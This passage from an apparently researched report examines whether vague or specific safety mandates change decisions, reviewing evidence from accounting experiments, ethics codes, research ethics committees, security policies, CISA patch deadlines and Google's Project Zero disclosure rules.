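Hunter and colleagues then showed that the advantage can reverse. They gave the lease decision to 135 experienced preparers of financial statements, more than half of them chief financial officers, and varied both the standard and the managers' pay. Some participants read that managers could sell their company stock at any time, others that managers had to hold it for five years. Preparers reported more aggressively under the precise standard when managers could sell at any time, as in the earlier research, but more aggressively under the vague standard when managers had to hold the stock. Hunter and colleagues suggest that long-term incentives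 shift people's attention from what regulators will say to the company's longer-term goals.

This supports the argument that the effect of wording depends on what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose. A precise threshold may therefore do little good while managers' bonuses depend on the next launch. But the experiments measured how far people leaned towards the answer that paid them, so they are weak evidence of whether a cautious answer was correct. They also tested the people a rule restrains, not those who enforce it. A safety reviewer who can veto a project is tempted to be too cautious, and fear of having to justify an approval could make her more so.

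The fear of being second-guessed may also be partly mistaken. *Are Juries More Likely to Second-Guess Auditors under Imprecise Accounting Standards?* reports an experiment in which jurors under an imprecise standard questioned auditors' judgments more when the client had reported conservatively, but less when the auditor had allowed aggressive reporting. If product teams learn that nobody challenges their reading of "safe", a vague mandate could lose any restraining effect it had.

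### Broad ethical codes

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a text much closer to "keep things safe". In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, they presented 11 ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, and found no observable effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

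The experiment replicated earlier research on ethical decisions, adapted to software. It is good evidence that pointing people to a broad code does not change much by itself, but 168 people are too few to rule out an effect as small as the lowest estimate for if-then plans. The researchers did not test a more specific code, so the result cannot show whether detail would have helped. Developers may already have known what the code would recommend. If so, the code would matter mainly when a developer needs something to cite against a manager, and participants answering a questionnaire alone were not in that situation.

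A broad principle has worked better on language models. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu and colleagues (2023) trained models using feedback from another AI model that applied written principles. One version used a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models learned from it to be generally harmless and to express no interest in power, although longer lists of principles still gave finer control over particular harms. The result offers only limited support for mission statements in companies, because the same AI judge applied the principle throughout training, without commercial pressures such as a product launch.

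### Agreement between professionals

When people apply the same broad instruction, their answers can differ much more than their managers realise. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes noise audits, in which an organisation gives its professionals identical cases to judge separately.

Executives at one insurance company expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent. If one underwriter set a premium of $9,500, for example, another might set $16,700. The underwriters were trained and experienced, and they were working towards the same general aim.

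Judges show similar variation. Kahneman and colleagues recount a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously in only 3 on whether to send the offender to prison. Federal guidelines that took effect in 1987 confined judges to narrow sentencing ranges, which provided something close to a test of specific criteria. Courts often assign cases to judges at random, so researchers can compare how severe different judges are. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) estimates that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from about 17 per cent before the guidelines to about 11 per cent in their early years.

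In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2015) found that differences between judges then roughly doubled. The text of the guidelines had hardly changed, so the earlier consistency must have depended a good deal on their being binding. Many judges had disliked the binding version because it made them treat different offenders alike, a problem that can't be seen by measuring how often judges agree.

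Backof, Bamber and Carpenter (2016), in *Do auditor judgment frameworks help in constraining aggressive reporting?*, tested a looser judgment framework with managers and partners at the four largest accounting firms. The framework required them to evaluate the pros and cons of alternative accounting methods, and it helped them restrain aggressive reporting by clients. A safety team could do something similar with fairly little effort by having reviewers write down the case for launching and the case for waiting before they choose.

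Checklists have a more mixed record. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals in eight cities introduced a 19-item list. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found that deaths at 101 hospitals went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance, although the hospitals reported almost universal use of the lists. Both studies compared periods before and after the lists were introduced, without randomisation, so other differences may explain the contrast. It is still what one would expect if some of the Ontario teams were marking items as done without properly doing them.

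### From short tasks to safety decisions

The accounting experiments probably transfer best to safety decisions inside companies, because the participants were senior professionals, the evidence was ambiguous, and one answer paid better than the other. But each participant decided alone, in a single sitting, and without pressure from a chief executive. The effect sizes in the studies of goals and plans are a much weaker guide, because those studies mostly count things such as words made or appointments kept, and there is no equivalent count for a reviewer who blocks a launch that might have been harmless.

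In the 2024 analysis, if-then plans worked better when people rehearsed them, but a company may go years without having to act on its most drastic trigger. It could practise with an invented test result and work through who would declare the threshold crossed, who would stop the work and who would tell customers. A rehearsal would expose missing instructions, such as a deadline that nobody set, though it cannot reproduce the commercial pressure of a real halt.

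Noise audits are well suited to other settings because they do not require a known correct answer. An AI company could give the same test results and proposed safeguards to each of its safety advisers separately and record their recommendations before they meet. With only a few major models a year, the company would need invented cases to estimate reliably how much the recommendations vary. Research ethics committees provide more real cases, because researchers running a study at many hospitals have often had to submit the same protocol to each hospital's committee.

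## Ethics committees that reviewed the same study

A study at 40 American hospitals could once need approval from 40 institutional review boards. Each board read the same protocol, the document setting out what the researchers plan to do, and applied the same federal regulation, known as the Common Rule because many agencies share it. This was much like an unplanned noise audit with real cases. Robertson, in *Variability in Local IRB Regulation*, called such trials "gorgeous natural experiments with real stakes". He is a law professor who noticed that boards differed when he changed universities and his new board told him he had been exerting "undue influence" on participants by telling them how much he would pay.

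The experiment has flaws. Hospitals differ in their patients and facilities, so some disagreement may be justified. A board that refuses a trial may drop out of the records that researchers later examine. Researchers are probably more likely to write up a frustrating approval process than a smooth one, so published examples may look worse than ordinary practice.

### The words left to judgement

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lists what a board must find before it approves a study.

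| What the board must find | Words left to judgement |
|---|---|
| The researchers minimise risks through good design and, where they can, procedures that patients would undergo anyway | "sound", "unnecessarily", "whenever appropriate" |
| Risks are in proportion to the benefits and to the knowledge gained | "reasonable", "importance" |
| The choice of participants is fair | "equitable" |
| Researchers will seek informed consent | Few here; a separate section gives the details |
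| Researchers will document consent, or the board will waive this | "appropriately" |
| Someone will monitor the data for safety | "when appropriate", "adequate" |
| The study protects privacy and confidentiality | "when appropriate", "adequate" |
| Vulnerable participants get extra protection | "likely to be vulnerable", "additional safeguards" |

The regulations are most detailed on consent, where they specify basic elements that a consent form should contain. Boards have no comparable list for weighing risk. The repeated reviews therefore show how boards handle a vague test and a fairly exact checklist under the same law.

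### Approval on different terms

*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman et al., 2001) surveyed 16 boards that had reviewed a trial comparing two ways of ventilating patients with acute lung injury. One board waived informed consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three let prisoners take part. The reading level of the consent forms they approved ranged from about eighth grade to one year of college.

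The forms varied despite the exact checklist. Only 3 of the 16 contained every basic element the regulations specify. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, and three lacked three or four. Comparing a form with a list is one of the easiest tasks a reviewer has, so specific wording isn't enough if nobody checks that reviewers follow it. The study cannot show how often boards refuse, because all 16 boards belonged to institutions that took part in the trial.

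*Variation in institutional review board responses to a standard protocol* (Stair and colleagues, 2001) examined how 44 boards reviewed the same asthma trial. The median board took 38 days to approve it, and the middle half took between 26 and 62 days. Boards requested an average of 3.5 changes per site, although eight approved the application with few or no changes. The changes involved the consent form at 91 per cent of sites and the research process at 43 per cent. Yet every board eventually approved the same basic protocol, with the same eligibility criteria, treatment and data collection.

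An observational study at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals drew an even wider range of responses. Green and colleagues, whose 2006 account Robertson quotes, had designed the study to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites granted it, 31 insisted on full review, one exempted the study although it did not qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky. About three-quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission. The researchers spent 4,680 hours of staff time on approvals, or more than 100 hours per site.

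In these American studies, the committees differed mostly in the conditions, the wording and the time taken. Similarly, *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) reports that earlier studies, including Edwards, Stone and Swift (2007), found committees relatively consistent in their final opinions but often inconsistent in their reasons.

Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006) examined 18 applications that three British committees had each reviewed independently. The committees agreed on 11 and differed on 7, which gave a kappa of 0.286. The 95 per cent interval runs from just below zero to 0.73, so the result is compatible with agreement no better than chance and also with fairly good agreement.

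### Refusal and negotiation

Later British exercises found many more refusals. In the UK, a single committee reviews each multi-site health study, so researchers had to arrange repeat reviews. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi sent the same application to 12 committees whose members did not know about the exercise. The trial would compare continuing milk feeds with withholding them while premature babies received blood transfusions. Both practices were already common, and nobody knew which was better at preventing a gut disease that affects about 500 very premature babies a year in the UK and kills about a third of them. Hospitals would enrol babies unless their parents opted out.

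Nine of the 12 committees approved the trial, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid. All 12 judged the same plan for neonatal units across the UK, so local conditions cannot explain the split. If the consent process was either acceptable or unacceptable, at least three committees were wrong.

Trace and Kolstoe analysed two more exercises, run by England's Health Research Authority, in which the committees knew they were taking part and could not question the researchers. The table shows how often two committees picked at random from each group would disagree on whether to refuse the study.

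| Study | Committees | Refusals | Pairs that split | Room for negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma treatment, US | 44 | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Observation at veterans' hospitals, US | 43 | 1 | 5% | Yes |
| Sleep boxes for newborns, England | 20 | 5 | 39% | None |
| Feeding premature babies, UK | 12 | 3 | 41% | Limited: the researchers defended opt-out consent |
| Chinese herbal medicine, England | 15 | 6 | 51% | None |

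Refusals were frequent only where the researchers could not reply or had decided beforehand not to give way. One committee that rejected the feeding trial wanted parents to sign an agreement, and in an ordinary application the researchers might have added a form. The table suggests that the low refusal rate in the American studies partly reflects researchers' willingness to accept whatever a board asks, since an application that could have been refused is recorded as an approval once they comply. It does not prove that negotiation explains the gap, because the studies also differed in how contentious they were.

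Boards also have reasons to prefer approving studies with conditions. A reviewer who fears blame can easily ask for another paragraph in the consent form as a precaution. The rules also make it easier to burden research than to stop it, because a reviewer working alone under the expedited procedure can demand changes but can't reject a study. A board that almost never rejects studies may therefore still impose many arbitrary burdens on researchers.

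The boards do not cause all of the delay. In the asthma trial, investigators took a median of 58 days to submit their applications after receiving the protocol, longer than the boards then took to approve them. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, found a similar pattern in a quality-improvement study at 14 sites, where submission took an average of 45 days and approval 14. They suggested that unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the regulations slowed submission. If so, a vague mandate also burdens applicants, who must guess what the reviewer will want, as Kaplow's theory of standards predicts.

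*Navigating the institutional review board approval process* (2014) reported that less experienced investigators in a multi-centre critical care study had significantly more difficulty getting the same protocol approved. They may have written worse applications, or their experienced colleagues may have known what their boards liked.

### Too much review and too little

The veterans' study shows that a committee can expand its work into low-risk research without reducing risk. Green and colleagues report that 23 sites required consent-form sections that did not apply to the study. Five sites wanted doctors to sign a health-privacy consent, although the researchers asked them for no health information. Twelve sites requested changes that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

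McWilliams and colleagues (2003) found that 31 boards rated the risk of one genetic study anywhere from minimal to high. The boards required between one and four consent forms, and ten did not ask for the agreement of children taking part. Requiring four forms gives participants more to read without making the study less risky, though a board may believe it is being careful.

The opposite failure appears after approval. A provision in the Code of Federal Regulations authorises boards to observe the consent process and the research, or to send someone else to do so, but does not require it. In 1998 the health department's inspector general complained in *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform* that boards conducted minimal continuing review of approved studies. Finding out whether a frightened patient understood a consent form requires someone to visit the hospital, which is harder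 than correcting the form at a desk.

Boards can also miss a bad project at the outset. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used fictitious companies to test the review system. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that the system was "vulnerable to unethical manipulation". One commercial board, Coast IRB, approved GAO's fake protocol and later closed, while two others rejected it, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. The sample was tiny and deliberately unrepresentative. Applied Clinical Trials reported that GAO had looked for the boards that required the least initial paperwork, as a dishonest company might.

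This is the only test here in which the right answer was clearly no. The studies of repeated review used projects that their own researchers considered worth doing, so they provide good evidence that review delays and burdens safe projects, but almost no evidence of how often boards catch dangerous ones.

### Local precedents and the defence of variation

Laura Stark's ethnography *Behind Closed Doors* (2012) helps explain why boards applying the same regulation reach different decisions. Stark observed board meetings and found that members judged new proposals by comparing them with studies their own board had already handled. She called these earlier decisions "local precedents". Over time a board can turn "reasonable" into a fairly stable set of private rules. A researcher who stays at one university may find its board quite predictable, but one who moves, as Robertson did, finds that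 the next board has different rules.

This makes some of the variation less random than it looks from outside. Robertson cites Miller and Wright, who argued from research on prosecutors that internal office policies can produce consistent choices even when the law leaves wide discretion. He called for research into whether boards have similar constraints. Local precedents seem to be one such constraint, but a board can be consistently wrong, and outsiders cannot easily challenge a precedent they have never seen.

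Defenders of local review say that boards should reflect the values and circumstances of the people they protect. They are plainly right when, for example, a hospital knows that many of its patients cannot read English, or that it has no one available at night to monitor a risky treatment. Robertson was more doubtful about broad appeals to local values and asked whether people in Idaho are really more susceptible to research risks than people in Arizona.

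Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 board chairs, members and administrators for *The Myth of Community Differences as the Cause of Variations Among IRBs* (2011). They often defended differences between boards as reflecting community values. Klitzman concluded that the differences often had more to do with institutions and personalities than with the research participants' communities. People's own accounts are weak evidence about causes, but his conclusion fits the feeding trial, where committees disagreed about a national study.

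Moral disagreement is a better defence of that split. The three committees that refused the feeding trial objected to how the researchers would obtain consent, and according to Trace and Kolstoe, two of them seemed to consider opt-out consent unsuitable for any randomised trial. A committee can sincerely hold that view even if the trial adds no risk for the babies. But the decision depended on which committee the administrative office assigned, and parents and researchers had not chosen that committee for its moral position.

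### When parts of the mandate became more specific

England's Health Research Authority tried to reduce inconsistency by giving committees a template with ten areas to consider, including risks and benefits, recruitment and consent. The template sets the topics for discussion but not the conclusions. Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments from each exercise into themes and called a theme a "top theme" if more than half the committees raised it.

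The 15 committees reviewing the herbal medicine study raised 130 themes, only eight of which were top themes. On average, top themes made up 23 per cent of the themes a committee raised, compared with 35 per cent for the sleep boxes and 32 per cent for the feeding trial. They made up more than half of a committee's list in only one of the 47 reviews. These figures overstate disagreement about serious matters, because they also count trivial and favourable comments. Still, committees noticed different things despite sharing an agenda. Some minutes recorded no issues in an area but then listed issues from that area in the reasons for the decision.

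The minutes also did not explain why some committees refused the herbal medicine study while others with similar discussions asked for changes. A template could address this more directly by having committees state which unresolved problem would justify refusal. Gale and colleagues called for something similar, guidance on opt-out consent. One clear rule could have settled most of the disagreement between committees in their case, because all three refusals had the same cause. A single rule would help much less with the herbal medicine study, where the objections varied.

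In the US, the revised Common Rule, most of which took effect in 2018, was meant to take some work away from ethics boards. The health department's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) has a separate section on exempt research. One newer exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance, such as having volunteers solve puzzles. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, among other conditions.

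For some exempt research, boards carry out only a "limited" review. When researchers want to store identifiable data or tissue for later studies under a broad consent, the Code of Federal Regulations replaces the usual criteria with three narrower ones. The board must check that the researchers will obtain the broad consent properly, that they will document it or have a valid waiver, and that any change in how they store the material protects privacy. It no longer has to make the most open-ended judgement, which is whether the risks are "reasonable".

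Someone still has to decide whether a study belongs in an exempt or low-risk category, and boards have been inconsistent about this for years. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* describes a patient-safety study at five hospitals. Review ranged from exemption by one board to full committee review at another, which required verbal consent from patients and staff. Approval took between six weeks and six months. Most of these comparisons predate the revised categories, so they cannot show whether the new wording helped. But they show that boards can disagree about which studies are exempt even when the rule is clear about what happens to exempt research.

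A lighter category of ethics review, such as expedited review, may not be faster in practice. According to *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, 68 hospitals took between 1 and 303 days to approve an identical protocol, with a median of 30 days for expedited review and 25 for full-board review.

In September 2026, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reported that HHS had given notice of a rule that would redefine "undue influence" on vulnerable participants. Gill criticises the plan as a way to reduce burdens on researchers at participants' expense. A definition could prevent disputes like the one over Robertson's payments, but boards would apply a weak definition just as consistently as a strong one.

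### One board for every site

The *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (Federal Register, 2017) gave institutions until 20 January 2020 to start relying on a single board for each study they shared. Before this change, supporters of central review had argued in *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* that multiple reviews could lead sites to treat patients differently without ethical justification.

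The requirement's effect on speed is unclear. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*, a 2024 case study, reports that the first institution took 11 months to get approval under a shared arrangement, while later hospitals averaged one month. The study compares this with an average of two months for industry-associated studies at a network of research centres. The shared board is faster for a hospital that joins later, but the trial as a whole might have started sooner without it if several hospitals could have applied to their own boards at the same time.

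The case study also cites an analysis by Abbott and colleagues in which shared boards reached decisions on industry trials in a fifth of the time that local boards took. That figure covers only the board's own work. Many universities add a local sign-off, and institutions need legal agreements before they can rely on each other's boards, so researchers may not benefit much from the faster decisions.

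The dispute was still going in July 2026. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, disputed Min-Fu Tsan's claim that the single-board requirement has eliminated the delays caused by multiple reviews. Pearce wants patients with fatal diseases to have more say over their own risks, and he selects evidence that supports his view. He cites a 2023 study by Green, Goodman and colleagues, which found that the reform had often "shifted or even increased burden rather than reduced it". He also cites a multi-site study in which the median time from the kickoff call to central approval was 216 days. That period probably includes time the researchers spent preparing their application, so not all of it can be attributed to the board.

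Pearce's most useful example is Real-Time IRB, a project that he says cut turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. The project could not change the federal criteria, so the improvement must have come from how people organised the work. Vague wording may explain why boards ask for different things, but applications do not have to wait in a queue because of it.

Centralisation also changes who is affected when committees disagree. If a research office had picked one of Gale's 12 committees at random to review the feeding trial, the trial would have had a one-in-four chance of being refused for the entire country. If each committee had reviewed it locally instead, three-quarters of the sites could have gone ahead. A single board treats every site in a study the same way, but two similar studies can still get different decisions if they go to different boards.

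Commercial boards now handle much of this work. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that independent boards, which don't belong to the institutions conducting the research, increased their share of reviews of certain investigational drug research from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021. The number of independent boards fell over the same period, largely through consolidation. A sponsor that can choose its board has a reason to avoid a strict one, and a board that depends on sponsors' fees has a reason to be lenient. Fear of blame usually has the opposite effect, making reviewers more cautious.

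The federal requirement does not cover many industry trials because they have no federal funding. In *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and devices, proposed extending the single-board model to the trials it oversees. Nearly four years later, BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) still listed the change as a plan that needed formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year.

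### Whether participants are safer

Nobody has established how well boards protect participants. GAO reported that the two federal agencies overseeing about 2,300 boards inspected them for compliance with regulations but had not assessed whether the boards' reviews were effective. One agency aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other averaged 133 a year. At that combined rate, inspecting every board once would take about 17 years.

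Inspectors favour what is easy to count. The committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections acknowledged that they tend to emphasise administrative matters, such as whether enough members attended a meeting and whether consent forms contained the required elements (SACHRP, 2023). It called inspections, accreditation and training "proxies for quality and effectiveness". A board could do well on all three and still approve a badly designed trial.

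GAO had recommended that the agencies convene experts to examine ways of measuring the boards' effectiveness, and implement them "as appropriate". The agencies held public meetings and collected advice. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, although HHS had adopted no new measure. Doctors, sponsors and safety monitors also protect participants, so a board's own contribution is hard to isolate. But without some measure of it, no one can show whether an extra month of review prevented an injury or only delayed a useful treatment.

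Mock protocols, one of the options GAO suggested, would fill part of the gap. An agency could insert known dangers into otherwise ordinary applications and count how many boards found them. It would also have to include harmless applications, because a board that refused everything would otherwise appear to catch every danger.

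## Records from security teams: general remits, deadlines and automatic stops

Security is a good place to check whether a deadline changes what people do, because the steps in fixing a software flaw can be dated, while the harm an ethics committee prevented is hard to identify. Someone reports a flaw on one day, the maker releases a patch (a corrected version) on another, and scans can detect when an exposed machine receives it. The evidence on the broader instruction to "keep the company secure" is weaker and comes mostly from interviews and surveys.

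### Security under a general remit

Security policies often ask staff to do things that don't help them do their jobs. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not comply. They concluded that each employee will put only limited effort into security. Staff weigh the nuisance of a precaution against its benefits, and once the total nuisance becomes too great, they start skipping precautions, including useful ones. A security team that adds a rule bears almost none of this nuisance, like the reviewer in the earlier example who felt only a tenth of the loss of a launch.

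*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) draws on 118 interviews at a multinational company. Some employees who found the official policy unworkable made their own security arrangements instead. The researchers called these shadow security because the official security staff usually could not see them. For instance, a team that can't get a new colleague access to a folder in time might agree to email the files with a password. This breaks the policy but preserves some of the protection it was meant to provide. Kirlappos and colleagues advised companies to learn from these workarounds instead of suppressing them.

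Interviews are better for learning people's reasons than for measuring how common a behaviour is. They also give little support for always preferring specific wording, because employees will evade even an exact password rule if it stops them working. A vague instruction to patch "in a timely manner" has a different weakness. It leaves a busy engineer free to decide that next month is soon enough, much like the imprecise laws in Feldman and Teichman's experiment.

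When a security team objects to a project, many companies let a manager sign a "risk acceptance", a record that he knows about the flaw and has chosen to go ahead. In principle, this makes the manager who would lose the project's benefits by stopping it also bear the harm if it goes wrong, which should improve his decision. But he won't bear most of the harm if it falls on customers, or if he has changed jobs by then. Silvanovich (2026) similarly argued in *Policy and Disclosure* that software makers decide which risks to expose their users to when they rank flaws by severity and leave some for later. She thinks this is often reasonable for minor flaws. Companies rarely publish their signed acceptances, so outsiders can't compare the risks managers accepted with the breaches that followed.

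Some companies go further and give a committee outside the development team the power to approve or refuse each software change. Forsgren, Humble and Kim examined these change-approval boards in *Accelerate* (2018), using large surveys of software professionals by the research programme DORA. External approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with such heavyweight approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

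This looks like a binding mandate that causes delay without improving safety, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict for a board that understands few of the changes it approves. The surveys can't establish that, however, because respondents chose to take part and rated their own organisations. A company with fragile systems may also have created a board in response to repeated failed changes. Ordinary failed changes are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Still, a safety case for these boards would need evidence of a benefit other than a lower failure rate.

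### The catalogue of exploited flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) replaced part of this general remit with deadlines in November 2021. CISA's *BOD 22-01* is a binding directive to civilian federal agencies, with some exceptions for national security and defence systems. It created a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The procedure has four steps:

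1. CISA confirms that a flaw has a public identification number, that there is reliable evidence of attackers using it, and that a clear remedy exists.
2. It adds the flaw to the catalogue with a repair date. The default was two weeks, or six months for flaws numbered before 2021, and CISA could shorten either in a grave emergency.
3. Agencies make the repair on every affected system. If they can't do so in time, they must take the system off the network.
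4. They report their progress, mostly through an automated dashboard, and CISA reports each year to the White House budget office, among others.

CISA grants no waivers, but it asks agencies with special difficulties to contact it so that it can understand the problem and the likely repair time. In CPO Magazine, the security practitioner Grimes welcomed the change from regulations that ask for critical patches "in a timely manner". CISA had specified which flaws were critical and, he said, had "officially defined 'timely'".

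The condition is a better proxy than the severity scores many organisations had used, which measure how bad an attack could be but not whether anyone is attempting it. CISA estimated that attackers had exploited less than 4 per cent of known flaws, and some damaging attacks combined several flaws with modest scores. Engineers who follow a rule based on severity therefore fix many flaws that nobody exploits and can postpone fixing some that attackers use.

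The exact deadlines look more arbitrary. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, Edwards (2024) found that CISA had mostly set three-week deadlines since early 2022, but could not work out why CISA chose its particular intervals. In *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, a review of the programme by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, CISA officials gave another set of deadlines, 15 days for internet-facing systems and 25 for the rest. Agencies could at least look up the due date for each flaw.

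Edwards works for Bitsight, which scans the internet for exposed systems. His study covered more than a million organisations and about a fifth of the catalogue. The table compares his results with CISA's own, and with Verizon figures reported in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

| Source and group | Measure | Listed flaws | Comparison |
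|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards, organisations worldwide | Time until half were fixed | 175 days | 621 days for unlisted flaws |
| Edwards, organisations worldwide | Fixed by CISA's deadline | 40% on average | Federal agencies 63% more likely to meet it |
| Goldstein and colleagues, federal agencies | Fall in the share exposed for 45 days or more | 72% | 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators |
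| Goldstein and colleagues | Average repair time | 9 days faster than unlisted flaws | 36 days faster if internet-facing |
| Verizon, organisations in its 2026 report | Fully fixed during the year | 26% in 2025 | 38% the year before |

The first row probably overstates the catalogue's effect. A flaw gets listed only if attackers are using it and a remedy exists, so engineers would have fixed many listed flaws sooner anyway. Edwards also noted that the gap depends heavily on severity. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports another Bitsight finding, that organisations fixed listed flaws 2.5 times faster when criminals were known to use them for ransomware, which locks up a victim's data for payment. Fear of a familiar attack may explain this, but shorter deadlines may also have contributed, since Edwards found that flaws with a one-week deadline were nearly twice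 as likely to have a ransomware link.

Comparing organisations bound by the directive with those that are not is more informative, because both can read the same public list. If other organisations met the deadline at roughly the overall rate of 40 per cent, the federal rate would be about 65 per cent. That would be a substantial gain, but about a third of the flaws would still be open after the deadline. CISA's own comparison also suggests a gain, though the state and local bodies in it had volunteered for its scanning service and may have started from a different level.

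So the list seems to have helped everyone somewhat, and the obligation seems to have helped further. Yet Directive 22-01 required agencies to report but did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Perhaps it was enough that a superior could see the numbers. Federal agencies also had CISA's help and may have had more money for the work, and none of these studies separates the effects of this support from the authority of the order.

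### What the catalogue misses

The catalogue leaves out a flaw that attackers are using if nobody has found a way to fix or contain it. This spares agencies an order they could not carry out, but some of the worst flaws never trigger a deadline. CISA also leaves out a flaw when it doubts the evidence of attacks, and only notes it internally. Goldstein and colleagues describe the investigation that confirming an attack can require, since skilled attackers leave few traces and even the software's maker may not know about the first attacks.

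Gathering evidence of exploitation also takes time. In October 2025 the security company Tenable, which keeps a rival list, calculated that a flaw took a median of 5 days to reach its list and 10 to reach CISA's. By CISA's count, attackers used 42 per cent of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75 per cent within 28 days. An agency that met every two-week deadline could therefore still have been broken into before the two weeks began.

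The trigger also works only after an attack has harmed someone. That is tolerable when the first attack is one of thousands and the warning protects everyone else. It would be a bad design for a danger whose first occurrence could be a catastrophe, which is why AI companies base their capability thresholds on tests of what a model could do.

Agencies can report only on the machines they know about, so a forgotten server makes their record look better than it should, whether or not they intend it. Directive 22-01 also focused on whether the repair happened, so an agency that patched a machine on time after an intruder had already entered would count as a success, though the intruder might still be there.

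### From two weeks to three days

CISA changed the deadlines in June 2026. One reason it gave was that attackers who use AI may need less time to exploit a flaw once a patch is released (CISA, 2026). Security Boulevard's *U.S. Officials Consider Three-Day Patch Rule in Wake of Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported that officials had begun to consider a three-day limit in May and were concerned about new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that were unusually good at hacking.

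Under the new directive, 26-04, the deadline for fixing a flaw depends on four factors: whether the machine is open to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control. Agencies have 3, 14 or 60 days, or until the next system upgrade. 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, explains that the three-day deadline applies when a publicly exposed machine has a listed flaw and attackers can either automate the whole attack or take total control. These are calendar days, and Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports that an agency may meet the deadline by disabling the system or taking it off the internet.

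The new directive draws finer distinctions, in Kaplow's sense, and sets shorter deadlines. The old one treated a listed flaw in a public web server much like the same flaw in an internal system for the cafeteria menu, an example CISA's officials had used. When CISA analysed one large agency, only 1 per cent of its flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. The hope is that engineers will stop rushing to fix harmless flaws and have time for the urgent ones.

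Two changes address weaknesses in the old measure. Agencies must now identify and tag every asset that outsiders can reach, which makes a forgotten server harder to overlook. In the most urgent cases, they must also check whether an intruder got in before the repair. Inside Privacy notes that the deadlines can change with the facts, so an agency that takes a machine off the internet may get more time. That gives agencies a reason to take protective steps immediately.

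Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The Verizon figures support his doubt. Organisations fully fixed a smaller share of listed flaws in 2025 than in 2024, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. Faster discovery of flaws makes short deadlines more necessary, but it also gives organisations more flaws to fix within them.

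Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new timetable, so there is no compliance record yet. In October, CISA was already setting deadlines of only a few days. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported one on a Tuesday, two days before it fell due.

### Google's disclosure deadline

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It can't order Apple or Microsoft to repair a flaw, but it can publish the details, and for years it set a fixed deadline for doing so. The maker had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, Project Zero published 30 days after the patch, and if not, on day 90. If the maker refused to treat the report as a security problem, Project Zero published straight away. For flaws that attackers were already using, the maker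 had 7 days to release a patch instead of 90.

Before Project Zero adopted deadlines, its researchers had spent over a decade letting each company choose when to disclose vulnerabilities. Project Zero (2019), in answers updated in July 2025, recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. After the change, one company responded 40 per cent faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team chose both examples itself, and the whole industry was paying more attention to security at the time, so they are weaker evidence for deadlines than the size of the improvements suggests.

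In February 2015, after public disputes over flaws in Apple and Microsoft products, Google added a 14-day grace period to its deadline for companies that had already scheduled a patch, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. Project Zero's headline figure is that companies fixed 95.5 per cent of flaws "under deadline". Subtracting the later cases from its full totals gives the results before the grace period.

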